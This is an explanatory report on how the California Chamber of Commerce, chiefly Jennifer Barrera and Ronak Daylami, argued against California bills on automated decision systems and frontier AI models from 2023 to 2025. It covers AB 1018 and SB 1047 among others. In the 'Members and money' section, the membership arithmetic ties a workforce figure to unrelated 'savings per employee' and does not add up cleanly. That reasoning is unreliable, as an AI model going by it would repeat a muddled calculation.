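# How the California Chamber of Commerce Argued About AI Bills: Jennifer Barrera, Ronak Daylami and the Alert Newsletter, 2023 to 2025

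## Who speaks for the California Chamber of Commerce on AI, and by what means?

The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, is a business association in Sacramento that lobbies the state legislature, the governor and state agencies on behalf of employers. It is more than 130 years old and is the largest general business lobby in California. Its staff work on taxes, water rights, workers' compensation and most other state policies that affect companies, and from 2023 to 2025 artificial intelligence became a regular part of their work. Legislators in those years wrote bills on software that helps decide who gets a job, an apartment or a loan, and on the very large general-purpose models that a few laboratories build. CalChamber opposed the main bills on both subjects. Jennifer Barrera, its president and chief executive, and Ronak Daylami, its advocate on privacy and technology, presented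 most of its case.

### Members and money

CalChamber says that it has nearly 12,000 members, that they employ a quarter of the state's private-sector workforce, and that more than two-thirds of them have 100 or fewer employees. Those roughly 8,000 small members can account for at most about 800,000 jobs. A quarter of the private workforce is close to four million people, based on the savings per employee that CalChamber (2025) credited to its lobbying that year. The larger third of the membership must therefore account for around three million of the jobs, and CalChamber's *Membership Profile* (2025) puts firms with 1,000 or more employees at only 4 percent of members. An advocate who speaks for small business is describing most of the members fairly, but the larger members provide most of the jobs.

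For tax purposes, the chamber is a business league, a kind of nonprofit whose donors get no deduction. ProPublica's *California Chamber Of Commerce* lists 2023 revenue of $29.3 million and expenses of $28.2 million. Part of the income comes from dues. The chamber's business also includes the online harassment-prevention training that California employers must provide, and posters, books and software on employment rules, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at California Chamber of Commerce*. The chamber therefore earns some of its money by explaining employment law that its lobbyists also try to shape.

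CalChamber's lobbying spending is public because organizations that hire lobbyists in California must report their costs to the secretary of state every quarter. Kimelman, a reporter at the news organization CalMatters, added up the 2024 reports in *Lobbyists Spent More Than $500M in Sacramento Last Year* and ranked CalChamber sixth in the state at $5,376,949, behind two oil lobbies, a utility, Google and a technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In the first quarter of 2024, the chamber lobbied on more than 100 bills and also approached several agencies, including the state's privacy regulator, according to KQED (2024).

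Nobody outside the chamber can tell how much of the $5.4 million was spent on AI. California does not require lobbyists to disclose which bills they worked on or which officials they met, according to the same CalMatters analysis (LAist, *Special interests poured more than half a billion dollars into California lobbying*). The totals also count some money twice, because when a company pays a trade group to lobby, the company reports the payment and the trade group reports the spending.

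### Barrera and Daylami

Barrera is an employment lawyer. From 2003 she worked at a firm that defends employers, and in 2010 she joined CalChamber, where she led its lobbying on labor and tax bills until the end of 2017. She then ran policy for the whole organization and became president and chief executive on October 1, 2021, succeeding Allan Zaremberg, who had held the post for 23 years. CalChamber's *Policy/Executive Team* (2025) credits her mainly with her success against bills on the chamber's annual "job killer" list and her work to change the Private Attorneys General Act, a 2004 law that lets workers sue employers over labor violations on the state's behalf. The AI bills also raise the question of who may sue, and for what. As chief executive she has also pursued a November 2026 ballot initiative to build essential projects faster, according to PPIC's *Jennifer Barrera*. The chamber's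 fact sheet still listed her as president and chief executive in late August 2026.

Before becoming a lobbyist, Daylami spent nearly ten years at the Capitol, almost six of them as senior counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where she handled bills on civil rights, liability and access to the courts. She then became chief consultant to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, heading the staff who write the analyses that members read before they vote. There she advised the chair, Ed Chau, during the negotiation and passage of the California Consumer Privacy Act, the 2018 law that gave Californians rights over the data companies hold on them. She had also worked in the state's technology department under two governors.

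After leaving the Capitol, Daylami joined the law firm Nielsen Merksamer as senior counsel in its government law section, and in March 2022 she moved to CalChamber to work on privacy. When CalChamber (2025) announced her promotion to vice president for advocacy in October 2025, it said her work had grown from privacy to include cybersecurity, emerging technologies and AI law. In December, Governor Gavin Newsom launched a California Innovation Council to advise the state on technology policy, and CalChamber (2025) reported that Daylami would serve on its working group on technology, economic development and workforce. By the end of 2025, the chamber's main witness on AI bills was therefore also an adviser to the governor, who signs or vetoes those bills.

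She has testified before the committee she once staffed, against SB 1047 in June 2024 and on SB 53 in September 2025. Ben Golombek, who heads the chamber's policy staff, also worked in the Legislature, as chief of staff to three Assembly members, one of them the chair of the Appropriations Committee. Lobbyists with this kind of experience know how a committee's staff think and when an amendment is still possible, but their experience is not evidence that the committee did what they asked.

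### Who does what

The chamber's 2025 staff index had no entry for artificial intelligence. The chamber assigned privacy, cybersecurity and economic development to Daylami, "technology" to Golombek, and labor and employment to Ashley Hoffman, another former employer-side lawyer, so different staff could handle AI bills depending on the subject. Daylami handled bills on automated decisions across the economy and on the safety of large models. Bills on software that manages workers fell under employment law, where someone other than Daylami usually spoke for the chamber.

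Daylami writes position letters, testifies, and contributes articles to *Alert*, the chamber's newsletter, which Ann Amioka has edited since 1982. The articles on her author page, CalChamber's *Ronak Daylami*, include several in favor of a bill: AB 2876, on teaching AI literacy in schools, which the chamber itself sponsored and Newsom signed in 2024. (A sponsor in Sacramento is the group that brings a bill to a legislator and campaigns for it.)

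Barrera speaks for the chamber mostly outside legislative hearings, through statements, speeches and interviews. CalMatters' *California Chamber of Commerce* logs who testified for the chamber and on which bill. The log's ten entries from September 11, 2025 to January 13, 2026 name six advocates, including Daylami but not Barrera.

The Chamber also takes part in elections. Martin Wilson, its executive vice president for public affairs, oversees one political action committee that supports candidates and another for ballot measures. He also directs JobsPAC, an employer-funded committee that spends independently on candidates it considers friendly to business. None of the three committees was set up for AI, but candidates for office include legislators who vote on AI bills.

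### How a bill moves, and where a lobbyist can reach it

Bills that start in the Assembly are labeled AB, and those that start in the Senate are labeled SB. A bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which consider its substance. AI bills have often gone to the privacy committee and then to the judiciary committee, which deals with liability and lawsuits. The appropriations committee then considers what the bill would cost the state. If the cost passes a set threshold, the committee puts the bill on its suspense file and decides on it later, together with hundreds of others, in a single rapid session without testimony. The committee can release the bill, with or without amendments, or hold it. A held bill usually dies with no recorded vote or stated reason, which is useful to opponents but makes it hard to work out later why they won.

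A bill that survives goes to the floor, where it normally needs 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly or 21 of 40 in the Senate. The other house then repeats the whole process. If that house amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor. One Senate bill in the California State Assembly (2026) daily file passed its first Assembly policy committee on June 24 and its second on June 29. Appropriations put it on the suspense file on August 5 and released it, with amendments, on August 13. The legislature was due to finish for the year on August 31. Important amendments can thus appear with two or three weeks left, and lobbyists have to respond within days.

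The governor may sign a bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Legislators can override a veto by a two-thirds vote but almost never do, so lobbying groups regularly send letters asking for one. Sessions last two years, so a bill that stalls in the first year can come back in the second. An author who lacks the votes on the floor may also move a bill to the inactive file and wait. When the Chamber of Commerce reviewed its priorities in July 2026, AB 1018, one of the main bills on automated decisions, had been on the Senate's inactive file since September 13, 2025.

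The committee hearing is the public part of this work, and it allows little time for testimony. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) is a transcript of the June 18, 2024 hearing at which SB 1047 came up. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the start that each side could have two main witnesses, with two minutes each. Everyone else could give a name, an affiliation and a position at the microphone. People could also submit written testimony through the committee's website.

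Daylami was one of the two main witnesses against the bill. Her statement was about 370 words long. The committee had just amended the bill so heavily that she told members the chamber was still reading the changes. The other witness came from a small San Diego company that forecasts local weather for farmers and landowners. Ten more people then registered opposition in a sentence or so each, nine of them for organizations. Witnesses get more time only if members question them after the testimony. Members can also question the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and that day they asked him the first question, which was about what harm there would be in waiting.

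A main witness can therefore name four or five objections and perhaps develop one. The detail has to go into letters and private meetings, and only the letters leave a public record.

### Letters and labels

In a coalition letter, several organizations state a shared position on a bill. One group usually drafts the letter and collects the other signatures. CalChamber also sends such letters to state agencies. In August 2026, it wrote about a labor regulation on behalf of itself "and the undersigned organizations" (CalChamber, 2026). A coalition letter lets a committee quickly see how broad the opposition is. But it makes CalChamber's own view harder to identify, since every signer has to accept the text. A long list of names shows that the signers agree on a position, but not how much each one cares about it.

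In its July 2026 status report, CalChamber (2026) labeled most bills "support," "oppose," "oppose unless amended" or "neutral." With "oppose unless amended," the chamber offers to drop its opposition if the bill's author makes particular changes, and authors sometimes accept. The chamber moved from "oppose unless amended" to "neutral" on AB 2545, a bill for a state panel on AI and the workforce, on April 15, 2026, once the panel included employer representatives. A plain "oppose" includes no such offer, though authors can still amend a bill enough to change the chamber's position.

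The chamber adds a second label to some of its positions. Since 2025 it has called the bills it most wants to stop "Cost Drivers" because it believes they would raise costs for businesses and consumers, and it uses "Cost Cutter" for bills it likes. "Cost Driver" replaced "job killer," the name on the list that made Barrera's reputation. The label is the chamber's own judgment and is separate from the estimates of state fiscal staff. The chamber can also remove the label. AB 1979, on AI in health facilities, became a "former Cost Driver" in 2026 after amendments softened its rules on oversight and liability.

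Each autumn the chamber publishes a record of how every legislator voted on its priority bills. The 2025 edition was the 51st, and CalChamber (2025) described it as a response to members who wanted to gauge their legislators' performance. Local papers report on the record. The Business Journal's *CalChamber vote record* (2026), on the edition of November 20, 2026, reported that Fresno-area Republican legislators had sided with the chamber on nearly every priority bill, while the region's Democrats had more often voted against it.

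### The main AI bills, 2023 to 2025

Two terms recur in these bills. An automated decision system (or "tool" in the earlier bills) is software that makes, or helps make, decisions about people. A consequential decision is one that significantly affects a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit or health care.

- 2023: AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) would have made developers and users of automated decision tools write yearly impact assessments, which are reviews of what a tool does and whom it might harm, and would have required notice to people facing a consequential decision.
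- 2024: AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) would have brought back the main duties of AB 331, including its ban on algorithmic discrimination.
- 2024: SB 1047 (Wiener) would have made developers of "covered models," which cost at least $100 million to train, assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm and build in a means of full shutdown.
- 2025: SB 7 (Jerry McNerney) would have made employers tell workers about automated decision systems and would have barred them from relying on such a system alone to discipline or dismiss anyone.
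- 2025: AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) would make developers test automated decision systems for consequential decisions, and would give the people concerned notice and a way to appeal.
- 2025: SB 53 (Wiener), now law, makes large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

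## What did they say about bills on automated decisions?

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried three times to regulate automated decision systems, with AB 331 in 2023, AB 2930 in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025. CalChamber opposed all three, and none became law. Checks for bias and notice to the people affected remained the core of the plan until the last weeks of the dispute, but most of the details changed, often after the chamber complained. In these bills a "developer" makes a system and a "deployer" uses it, so an employer that buys software to rank résumés is a deployer.

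The table draws on the analyses that legislative staff wrote for members to describe each bill's terms: the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2023) for AB 331, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024) for AB 2930 and *Automated decision systems* (2025) for AB 1018.

| | AB 331, April 2023 | AB 2930, July 2024 | AB 1018, early July 2025 |
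|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | Makes the decision or is a "controlling factor" | Makes it or is a "substantial factor" | Makes or "facilitates" it |
| Outside audits | None | None | For developers, and for deployers affecting more than 6,000 people in three years |
| Opting out | Only from fully automated decisions, if feasible | Same | From any covered system, with exceptions |
| Who could sue | Individuals | Public officials | Public officials |
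| Main fine | $10,000 a day for an assessment not submitted | $25,000 per violation involving discrimination | Up to $25,000 for any violation |
| Small deployers | Under 25 employees: no assessment unless the tool affected more than 999 people a year | Under 55 employees, same limit | No exemption by size |

AB 331 passed two policy committees but died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. AB 2930 passed the Assembly by 50 votes to 14 but died without a vote on the Senate floor. AB 1018 remained pending until the end of August 2026.

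### The first letter

On April 4, 2023, a week before AB 331's first hearing, Daylami wrote to the Assembly privacy committee about the bill on behalf of 18 organizations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The letter is available as CCIA's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023). Her first objection was to the private right of action, which would have let individuals sue over any violation. She wrote that companies were still working to comply with the state's consumer privacy law five years after it passed, and that the law had kept private lawsuits to a minimum.

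She then compared the bill's $10,000 fine with the privacy law's $2,500, or $7,500 for an intentional violation. The amounts are right, but the fine was narrower than she implied. It applied when a company failed to send a required assessment to the state's Civil Rights Department, not to every error in one. Still, each day of use without a submitted assessment was a new violation, so ten days would have cost $100,000. Her complaint that nobody could tell what counted as one "violation" was stronger, and the committee's staff suggested that Bauer-Kahan define the term.

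Daylami was also right that the bill's "right to cure," a chance to fix a problem before facing penalties, gave companies little protection. It protected a company against a court order but not against damages. To use it, the company had to state under penalty of perjury that no further violations would occur.

Her most vivid example was a hospital emergency room, where she said doctors using a triage tool would have to stop to notify patients whose lives were at stake and offer them a way to opt out. She was right about notice, which AB 331 required at or before the moment of use. Committee staff suggested an exception for emergencies, and AB 1018 later included one. Her objection to the opt-out was weaker, because AB 331 let people refuse only decisions based solely on software, and staff still make the decision when a tool helps them set the order of treatment.

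The letter also objected on practical grounds that developers and deployers each had to write a full assessment, even though a developer may not know how deployers use its product and deployers may not know how it works.

### What Bauer-Kahan changed in 2024

AB 2930 met several of these objections. Bauer-Kahan dropped the provision that let individuals sue. By July 2024 she had also exempted assessments from public records requests and let deployers that used a tool as intended rely on the developer's assessment. After businesses complained that "unjustified" differential treatment was unclear, she limited the definition of algorithmic discrimination to "unlawful discrimination."

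Some large companies came to support the bill, including Microsoft and Workday, which sells personnel software, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024). Workday wrote that a "wait and see" approach to AI was unworkable. CalChamber was still opposed that April. It still wanted a narrower scope, enforcement by the attorney general alone, weaker opt-out rules and a ban on separate local rules. The Senate committee's July list of opponents includes two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and ACLU California Action, but not CalChamber, though in later letters the chamber again called the bill's scope a fundamental flaw. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had complained of a "one-size-fits all" solution, a complaint the chamber also made.

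One change went against the chamber. Bauer-Kahan replaced "controlling factor" with "substantial factor," meaning anything that could alter the outcome, because labor and consumer groups worried that a company could escape the bill by having a person approve whatever the software recommended without reviewing it.

### The fight over AB 1018

The 2025 bill was tougher than its predecessors in several ways, and many of Daylami's new objections responded to new duties. Her letter of April 15, CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), had 13 signers and carried the "Cost Driver" label. She listed what she called minimal changes near the start and welcomed the absence of a private right of action near the end.

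She first asked for the bill's reach to be narrowed, which she had also criticized in 2023. In particular, she wanted an exemption for businesses with 100 or fewer employees, which would have covered more than two-thirds of the chamber's members. Unlike the exemptions in the earlier bills, hers had no limit based on the number of people affected. Headcount alone is a poor measure of potential harm, because a tenant-screening company with 30 employees can affect many renters.

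On penalties, she pointed out that AB 2930 had reserved the $25,000 fine for discrimination, while AB 1018 applied it to any violation, without allowing time to fix the violation first. If each missing notice counted as a violation, a company that failed to notify 1,000 applicants could owe $25 million. This was a reasonable worry because the bill did not specify how to count violations.

She wanted opt-outs removed entirely. She argued that a factory using cameras to keep workers without helmets out of a dangerous area could not reasonably let them opt out first. She also argued that if some groups opted out more than others, systems that keep learning from new data would become less representative. Finally, she questioned sending people back to human decision-makers with a long record of bias when the software had already passed its tests. That last argument depends on good tests, and in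 the same letter she asked that companies be allowed to test their own software.

She argued against outside audits on the grounds that there were hardly any auditors, "potentially only one." If the law required audits, she said, auditors could charge what they liked, and companies would have to show trade secrets to possible competitors. (Daylami also opposed audits of frontier models, for partly different reasons.) The Senate committee thought mandatory audits would stop competitors from cutting corners on safety but accepted that the market needed time.

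In July 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the chamber's objections and listed the changes Bauer-Kahan had agreed to make in response. She agreed to remove the opt-out right, drop audits for deployers, and delay them until 2030 for developers. She also agreed to reduce the number of local prosecutors who could sue and to replace personalized advance notices with a general one.

The chamber remained opposed. In a second letter under the same title, CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), dated August 13, it acknowledged these changes but said the one on notices had not been carried through. The new text allowed an automatic reply to deliver the notice, but the notice's contents were still specific to each person. This objection was fair, but the chamber also repeated old passages that no longer fit the bill. It acknowledged on the second page that the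 opt-out was gone, then later complained that deployers must offer one.

By September the chamber was campaigning mainly on cost. CalChamber's one-page flyer for senators, *Floor Alert* (2025), cited a Senate fiscal analysis that put the cost to four state bodies at nearly $80 million. The flyer described costs elsewhere in government as unknown, but also put them at "hundreds of millions". It said the cost to businesses would be "billions" and gave no calculation or source for that figure.

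Like the chamber, the University of California and the California Medical Association opposed the bill. The Judicial Council, the state courts' governing body, took an "oppose unless amended" position in its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025). On September 12, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that she wanted time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), she called the pause a commitment to getting the bill right, "not a retreat."

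She brought it back on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended, in a much smaller form. The Orange County Business Council, another opponent, described the changes in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026). The new version dropped the impact assessments and audits. Developers would mainly have to give deployers instructions and technical information. People would get an explanation and a chance to appeal only after an "adverse outcome," such as a refusal.

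The chamber still asked senators to vote no on AB 1018. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) ranked the bill's scope first among its objections and the notices and appeal rights second. It also warned against following Colorado, which had passed a broad law in 2024 and then replaced it. Yet the same flyer faulted AB 1018 because, unlike Colorado's new law, it didn't leave enforcement to the attorney general alone or allow a chance to fix violations before any penalty. The chamber could consistently like Colorado's enforcement rules and dislike the rest, but it was then treating Colorado partly as a model.

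The bill was ready for a Senate floor vote on August 30, according to FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service. It died after failing to pass by the deadline, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

### Would an appointment calendar have counted?

In both 2023 and 2025, Daylami asked legislators to imagine a business that checks its calendar to see whether it can offer someone an appointment or interview by a certain date. She meant the example to show that the bills would cover harmless tools. Whether the business has used software to make a consequential decision depends on the bills' definitions.

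AB 331 covered a tool only if it used AI and was specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to make consequential decisions or be a controlling factor in them. In a 2023 letter, Daylami quoted the words about marketing but ignored them in the example that came just after, in which a dental clinic's calendar has no opening before Friday and a patient goes without care until then. The calendar may well have controlled the result, but an ordinary calendar does not use AI, and nobody sold this one as a tool for deciding who gets dental care, so it fails the bill's test.

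The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought, however, that the bill likely covered systems that schedule fast-food workers' shifts, because its list of consequential decisions included assigning work automatically.

The July 2024 version of AB 2930 dropped the words about marketing. Any AI system that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision could now qualify, however it was marketed. A plain calendar still did not qualify because it is not AI, but an AI booking assistant that determined which patients were seen first was much harder to rule out.

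AB 1018 changed the definition again. It covered any process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that gives a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and that is designed or used to "assist or replace" human judgment. A product could therefore be covered because of how someone used it, even if it wasn't designed for that purpose. Daylami was right that "assist" and "facilitate" are loose words, and they could plausibly cover a job site's search results. But the calendar is a poor example, because it shows free times without recommending anyone, and the definition excluded databases and other compilations of data. CalChamber listed these conditions and exclusions in a footnote to the April letter but still treated the calendar as covered.

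Another of her examples, software that tells a business whether it needs more staff, has a different problem, because it informs a decision about the business before any particular applicant is involved. The 2026 text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), dealt with both examples by covering only systems that "profile" someone. To do that, a system had to take in a person's information and produce an output that evaluated the person or predicted outcomes specific to them, which a calendar does not do.

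So the example was wrong about the bills, but the complaint behind it became stronger between 2023 and 2025. The chamber's proposed remedy would have narrowed the 2025 bill a great deal. Daylami wanted it to cover only systems that fully replace human decision-making, with nobody in a position to change the result. That would leave out the software she described staffing agencies using, which searches a database, may return thousands of résumés and sometimes ranks them before a recruiter reviews the results. A person makes the final choice, but an applicant the software never returned can't be chosen. The chamber had also opposed AB 331, whose "controlling factor" standard was much closer to what it later asked for.

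### Does discrimination law already cover it?

Daylami's broadest argument was that California needed no new rule against biased software because discrimination is already illegal, whatever tool a company uses. She wrote in April 2025 that state law protects rights and is "not technology-specific." In 2024, the chamber had offered to sponsor a bill to make that explicit. Google made much the same argument against AB 2930.

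This is mostly right about what the law forbids, and Bauer-Kahan conceded a good part of it when she switched to "unlawful discrimination" in 2024. Her supporters answered that discrimination by software is hard to discover. A rejected applicant who does not know that software scored the application has little reason to suspect discrimination, and cannot see the results for everyone else. Bauer-Kahan told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the role of these systems is hidden from consumers. The committee's example was an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that gave applicants one to five stars and turned out to favor men. Amazon's specialists found the problem by examining the results, and the bills would have required that kind of examination.

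Daylami's letter also argued that AB 1018 might quietly expand liability. She cited a 1991 state supreme court decision, *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV*, to show that the Unruh Civil Rights Act, California's main law on discrimination by businesses toward their customers, usually requires proof of intent. A policy that harms one group more than others generally does not violate that act, although it can violate the state's employment and housing law. But this point works against her, because software is often biased without anyone intending it. Where only the Unruh Act applies, existing law may not reach the typical case.

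Automated decisions can harm anyone through error, even without discrimination. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan state system wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and some lost their homes, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Notice and appeal provisions would help in such cases, where civil rights law does not. Deleting those provisions from AB 1018 was the chamber's highest priority after changing the bill's scope.

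Daylami replied that human decisions are also biased and are harder to inspect, while software leaves a record. That is a good argument both for using software and for requiring someone to check the record. She said many companies already do such assessments, which suggests that requiring them would add less cost, at least for those companies.

### The privacy agency's rules

Two state agencies were writing their own rules on automated decisions throughout this dispute. In 2023 Daylami gave this as a reason for caution about AB 331. By 2025 she was also objecting to the agencies, saying they were getting ahead of elected officials. The two complaints are consistent if the goal is a single set of rules written by the Legislature, but in the meantime they amounted to opposing both the legislators and the agencies that were writing rules.

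Her main target was the California Privacy Protection Agency. Chamber representatives had testified at its board meetings that its draft rules exceeded the authority voters gave it. Proposition 24, which voters passed in 2020, required the agency to regulate access and opt-out rights for automated decision-making technology, so the disagreement was over how much authority that gave it. The agency's November 2024 draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. Its final rules, approved in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which is close to the limit Daylami wanted in AB 1018.

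The other agency, the Civil Rights Council, finished rules applying employment discrimination law to automated systems. The rules took effect on October 1, 2025, and made her claim about existing law more persuasive, at least for hiring.

### Software that manages workers

Ashley Hoffman handled the chamber's labor portfolio, which included SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 bill on automated decision systems in the workplace. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its notice rules would burden businesses using even the most innocuous tools.

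Newsom signed its successor, SB 947. Shortly before he did, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explained that the bill bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, a ban no other state has. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the output, tell the worker about it and, on request, describe the data used. The law therefore also covers decisions in which a human takes part, which the chamber had wanted AB 1018 to exclude.

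## What did they say about bills on the most powerful AI models?

CalChamber opposed both of Senator Scott Wiener's bills on frontier models. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 outright, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 it took a softer position, "oppose unless amended", on SB 53, which Newsom signed. SB 1047 would have made developers take steps to prevent certain harms and answer in court if they did not, while SB 53 mostly makes them disclose what they are doing. Much of the chamber's 2024 case was about liability and no longer applied in 2025, but its complaint about which models and companies to cover applied to both bills.

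### What each bill required

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the version the committee debated in June 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. The computing threshold was about ten times the computing power behind the best models of the time. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to put reasonable safeguards in place, and the bill banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside audits would have started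 in 2028.

SB 53 uses the same figure for computing power but has no ban on release and no shutdown requirement. A developer over that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers choose their own safety measures but must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

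### The letter of spring 2024

On April 5, 2024, the week SB 1047 passed the Senate Judiciary Committee, CalChamber summarized its letter to legislators in *Alert*. The chamber objected that the bill regulated the technology itself rather than its high-risk uses. Developers could be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's harmful uses of their models, and the chamber wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable instead.

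Two of the duties were especially hard to meet for open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify a model. They could not shut down copies running on other people's computers, and they would have had to monitor how everyone used those copies in order to report every safety incident. The letter also criticized the definition of an incident for using the word "unsafe" without explaining it.

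The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department, and the chamber feared that its safety tests and benchmarks would conflict with federal rules. The chamber also thought the penalties were too harsh. A first violation could have cost a developer up to 10 percent of what it had spent on the model, excluding labor, and later violations up to 30 percent. A court could also have ordered the developer to delete the model. The chamber warned of criminal liability too, because developers would have had to certify their safety findings under penalty of perjury.

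By June, Wiener had addressed some of these objections. The definition of an incident dropped the word "unsafe" and required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm. Amendments from the Assembly privacy committee limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

The committee's staff also accepted one of the chamber's best points. The bill had exempted developers who could determine, before training a model, that it would not have hazardous capabilities. The chamber called this a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model to test it. The staff agreed that the rule was confusing, and the amendments deleted the exemption. This removed the catch-22 but helped the chamber little, since every covered model now had to go through the full process.

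### Liability for other people's misuse

At the June 18 hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript, Daylami said these were the most substantial changes to the bill so far but did little to address the chamber's fundamental concerns. She still objected to "arbitrary thresholds," the shutdown requirement and the new division's power to change the threshold. She objected most to liability for downstream misuse, meaning harm done by someone who uses or modifies a model after its release. She said this liability made it significantly risky to develop AI in California, whether open-source or not.

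Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had better evidence for this than she offered. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone had fine-tuned it, or trained it further, with 3 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". The committee doubted that a developer could ensure safety across such a wide range of modifications. Its staff cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens can begin to change how OpenAI's models behave. Someone could therefore alter a released model with very little computing power while its original developer remained responsible for it. The amendments let the division revise the fine-tuning threshold, but only from 2027.

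Wiener replied that he had rejected strict liability, which would have made developers pay for harm even if they had acted reasonably. He said that only the attorney general could sue, and that a developer that had done the safety evaluation was protected. The last claim went too far, because the bill also required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener also said the bill's liability was much narrower than liability under existing law, which already lets anyone harmed by a model try to sue its developer. But when the committee's vice chair, Joe Patterson, asked whether the bill would stop those lawsuits, Wiener said it would not, so the bill would have added a narrow legal risk to the broad existing one.

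Daylami made a weaker objection to the shutdown rule, saying it could apply to uses of a model that were not dangerous. The bill required developers to be able to shut everything down, but they would write their own conditions for doing so, and a court could order a full shutdown only after harm or when there was an imminent threat. Some harmless products might still have gone offline if they ran on the same model as a dangerous one.

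She also called the duties after training "unworkable." Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that researches how to test AI models and took no position on the bill, told the committee that such testing took weeks. He put the cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and single-digit millions, a small share of a $100 million training run. His estimate did not include the legal risk, which worried the chamber more.

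### Other states, Europe and Washington

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked the bill's opponents what would happen if it slowed development. Daylami said the chamber worried that businesses would choose to develop AI in neighboring states without such rules. Wiener called this "a little bit of a red herring," because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they built their models. In his reply, he did not address the chamber's other argument, that liability might discourage investment in large models everywhere.

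Bauer-Kahan then raised the European Union's AI Act. She believed it demanded considerably more than SB 1047 and could not see why companies that would have to comply with it objected to California's risk assessments. Daylami answered that the chamber had not had time to compare the two. She had heard that California's bill went further in some respects but could not confirm it. Her answer was reasonable that day because the amendments were new. But the chamber had been fighting the bill since at least April, and its long account of the dispute the following January contains no comparison with the EU law either.

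Daylami also said the federal government was acting on AI, and Bauer-Kahan asked which of its rules were enforceable. Daylami named none and said the chamber wanted to see what the federal work produced before deciding whether to build on it. Wiener said nothing enforceable was coming, and that critics had attacked him for modeling parts of the bill on President Biden's executive order.

### Did SB 1047 demand a guarantee?

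Two weeks later Laura Bennett, not Daylami, testified for the chamber before the Assembly Judiciary Committee. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Bennett says the bill would make developers "guarantee" that they could prevent certain harms. She compares it to making engine designers certify that nobody could build a dangerous car around their engine, and holding them automatically liable if someone did.

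Wiener said the claim about a guarantee was "simply untrue," and the bill's text supports him, since it called for "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an "unreasonable risk." He also used the engine comparison to defend the bill, saying that carmakers must follow safety rules when they design engines, even though nobody expects them to rule out every misuse. Bennett had a stronger argument in saying that an engine maker is not normally responsible for what a stranger later builds.

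After SB 1047 was dead, CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025), which lists Daylami as the contact, still said that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability." It also called the bill's standard of "reasonable care" too vague. The complaints about guarantees and vagueness are inconsistent, because a developer that must take reasonable care is not guaranteeing a result. The complaint about vagueness is better, because nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable when the danger was a weapon that no model had yet helped to build.

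### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In a statement CalChamber published, Jennifer Barrera thanked him and said efforts to promote AI safety were "critical" but that this bill "missed the mark in key ways" and would have stifled innovation. She asked that any rules written in 2025 have clear and consistent definitions, conform to national standards and draw on the advice of computer scientists. She also wanted the state to enforce existing laws against harmful uses of AI and offered to work with legislators on the "safety and transparency" of frontier models.

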